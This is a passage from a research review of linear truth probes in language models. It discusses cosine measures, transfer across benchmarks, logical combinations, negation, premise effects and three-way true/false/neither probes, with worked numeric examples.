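The Mahalanobis cosine between two probes is the correlation between their scores on the test data. It can differ greatly from the ordinary cosine. For example, if the probes' directions are (1, 3) and (1, −3), and the data's two coordinates are uncorrelated with variances of 1 and 0.01, the ordinary cosine is −0.8 and the Mahalanobis cosine is 0.83. The directions look almost opposite, but the probes mostly rank the data the same way.

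In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the Mahalanobis cosine explained 98% of the variance in transfer, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The fit is close partly because a probe whose scores correlate strongly with those of a nearly perfect probe must also rank the statements well. But the result shows that low ordinary cosines are poor evidence for separate kinds of truth.

In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) estimated a direction for each benchmark as the average difference between a model's states for correct and incorrect answers, using about fifty questions. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the directions for ARC, a set of school science questions, and for the biology questions in the exam benchmark MMLU had a cosine similarity below 0.16 in absolute value. Yet using the ARC direction to choose answers to the biology questions gave accuracy 20 percentage points higher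 than ranking the answers by their probability as text. The MMLU direction gave no improvement on the same questions. Armstrong and colleagues attribute this to the small size of MMLU's validation sets, which have 10 to 30 examples. A direction estimated that badly would have a low cosine similarity with almost any other direction.

Armstrong and colleagues' results for *TruthfulQA* look more like a real difference. The ARC direction improved accuracy by only 5 points, compared with about 42 for a direction from *TruthfulQA* itself. They take this as evidence for a separate representation of "calibrated truthfulness". The *TruthfulQA* direction could also reflect the style of the benchmark's correct answers, which often reject what the question assumes.

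### Statements joined by "and" or "or"

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* tested whether probes for single statements also work on combinations of them. In Llama-3.1-8B, they worked on pairs joined by "and" and on pairs joined by "or", though somewhat less well on "or" pairs for three of the topics. This is weaker evidence for a unified truth variable than it seems, because a probe's score might just be the number of true statements in the pair.

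| True halves | Score | With "and" | With "or" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | True | True |
| 1 | 1 | False | True |
| 0 | 0 | False | False |

This score ranks every true "and" statement above every false one, and does the same for "or", even though it ignores which word joins the halves. Researchers can test whether the model represents the truth of the whole statement by taking two halves, exactly one of them true, and joining them first with "and" and then with "or". A probe for truth should score the "or" statement higher, because only that one is true.

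Transfer to negated statements is a harder test. Probes trained on affirmative statements transferred to negated ones on none of the six topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-3.1-8B and all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. However, *Probing the Geometry of Truth* counts any AUROC above 0.5, the chance level, as successful transfer. For the 8B model it also used layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found that polarity still had a strong influence, so probes at a later layer might have transferred better.

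The probes for single statements also transferred to question answering, on MMLU and on the model's own answers to TriviaQA. Poulis and colleagues describe this transfer as weaker than the transfer to logical combinations, and suggest that the difficulty of the questions may be one reason.

### Statements that depend on a premise

Whether a claim is true can depend on the text before it. "The children are wet" is plausible after "Four children are playing in some water", but we can't judge it without context. The latent-variable and log-odds views both predict that a relevant premise will change the probe's score, since it should change the model's estimate of truth and its log-odds of "True" and "Yes".

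Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tested this in Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and two versions of OLMo-7B. The scores generally responded to relevant premises, but often also to unrelated premises or random characters. Schouten and colleagues measured these errors relative to the effect of the relevant premise. If a relevant premise raises the score from 0.5 to 0.8 and an unrelated one raises it to 0.6, the error is 0.1/0.3, or about a third. Adarsh and colleagues likewise found that random context changed truth vectors, though usually less than relevant context did.

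A probe's response to random characters is hard to explain if the probe measures only truth, but random characters might disturb the model's own verdicts just as easily. Schouten and colleagues also read the model's states at the words "correct" and "incorrect", so their probes could be detecting whether the model expected that word, as could probes trained with contrast-consistent search.

Their intervention provides better evidence for a latent variable. They moved the model's state for the premise along the truth direction and measured where the later claim fell along the same direction. The results suggest that the model uses this direction partly to judge what follows from the premise, and not only to judge the premise itself. But the effect was on a second judgment of "correct" or "incorrect", so it doesn't show that the direction also influences ordinary text.

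### True, false and neither

A single axis from false to true has no separate place for statements that the model has no information about. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* tested 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters on such statements, made with invented names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". Ordinary true-or-false probes often confidently classified them as true or false. The paper therefore trained one probe to separate true statements from everything else, another for false statements and a third for statements that were neither.

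The first two probes did not point in opposite directions, as they should if truth and falsehood were opposite ends of one axis. Their effective rank, which is 1 if two directions lie on one line and 2 if they are perpendicular, was 1.93 for the paper's own method and 1.73 for a simpler one that used only the last token.

One log-odds axis can't produce this result by itself, because invented statements would fall somewhere in the middle and the best directions for "true" and "false" would still be opposite. Adding a signal for whether the model recognizes the names would be enough to produce it. Suppose true statements have the state (3, 1), false ones (−3, 1) and invented ones (0, 0), where the first coordinate is the log-odds and the second is recognition. The direction that separates true statements from the rest by the widest margin is (3, 1), and the one for false statements is (−3,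 1). Their cosine is −0.8. If the recognition coordinate for true and false statements were 3 instead of 1, the cosine would be 0.

So the result is evidence against a model that represents only one number about a statement, whether that is the log-odds or an estimate of truth. It doesn't show that truth and falsehood are separate signals. A plane would also fit the log-odds view if there were a third answer, such as "Unknown", because three answers have two independent log-odds.

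The paper's method adds another component that the "true" and "false" directions share. Its probes must also reject tokens that come before the claim is complete, such as "The city of", so both directions partly indicate that the claim is complete. This may be why they are less opposed than the directions from the last token. If the data contained only complete statements about real cities, "false" would mean the same as "not true", and the two probes would be exact opposites whatever the model represented.
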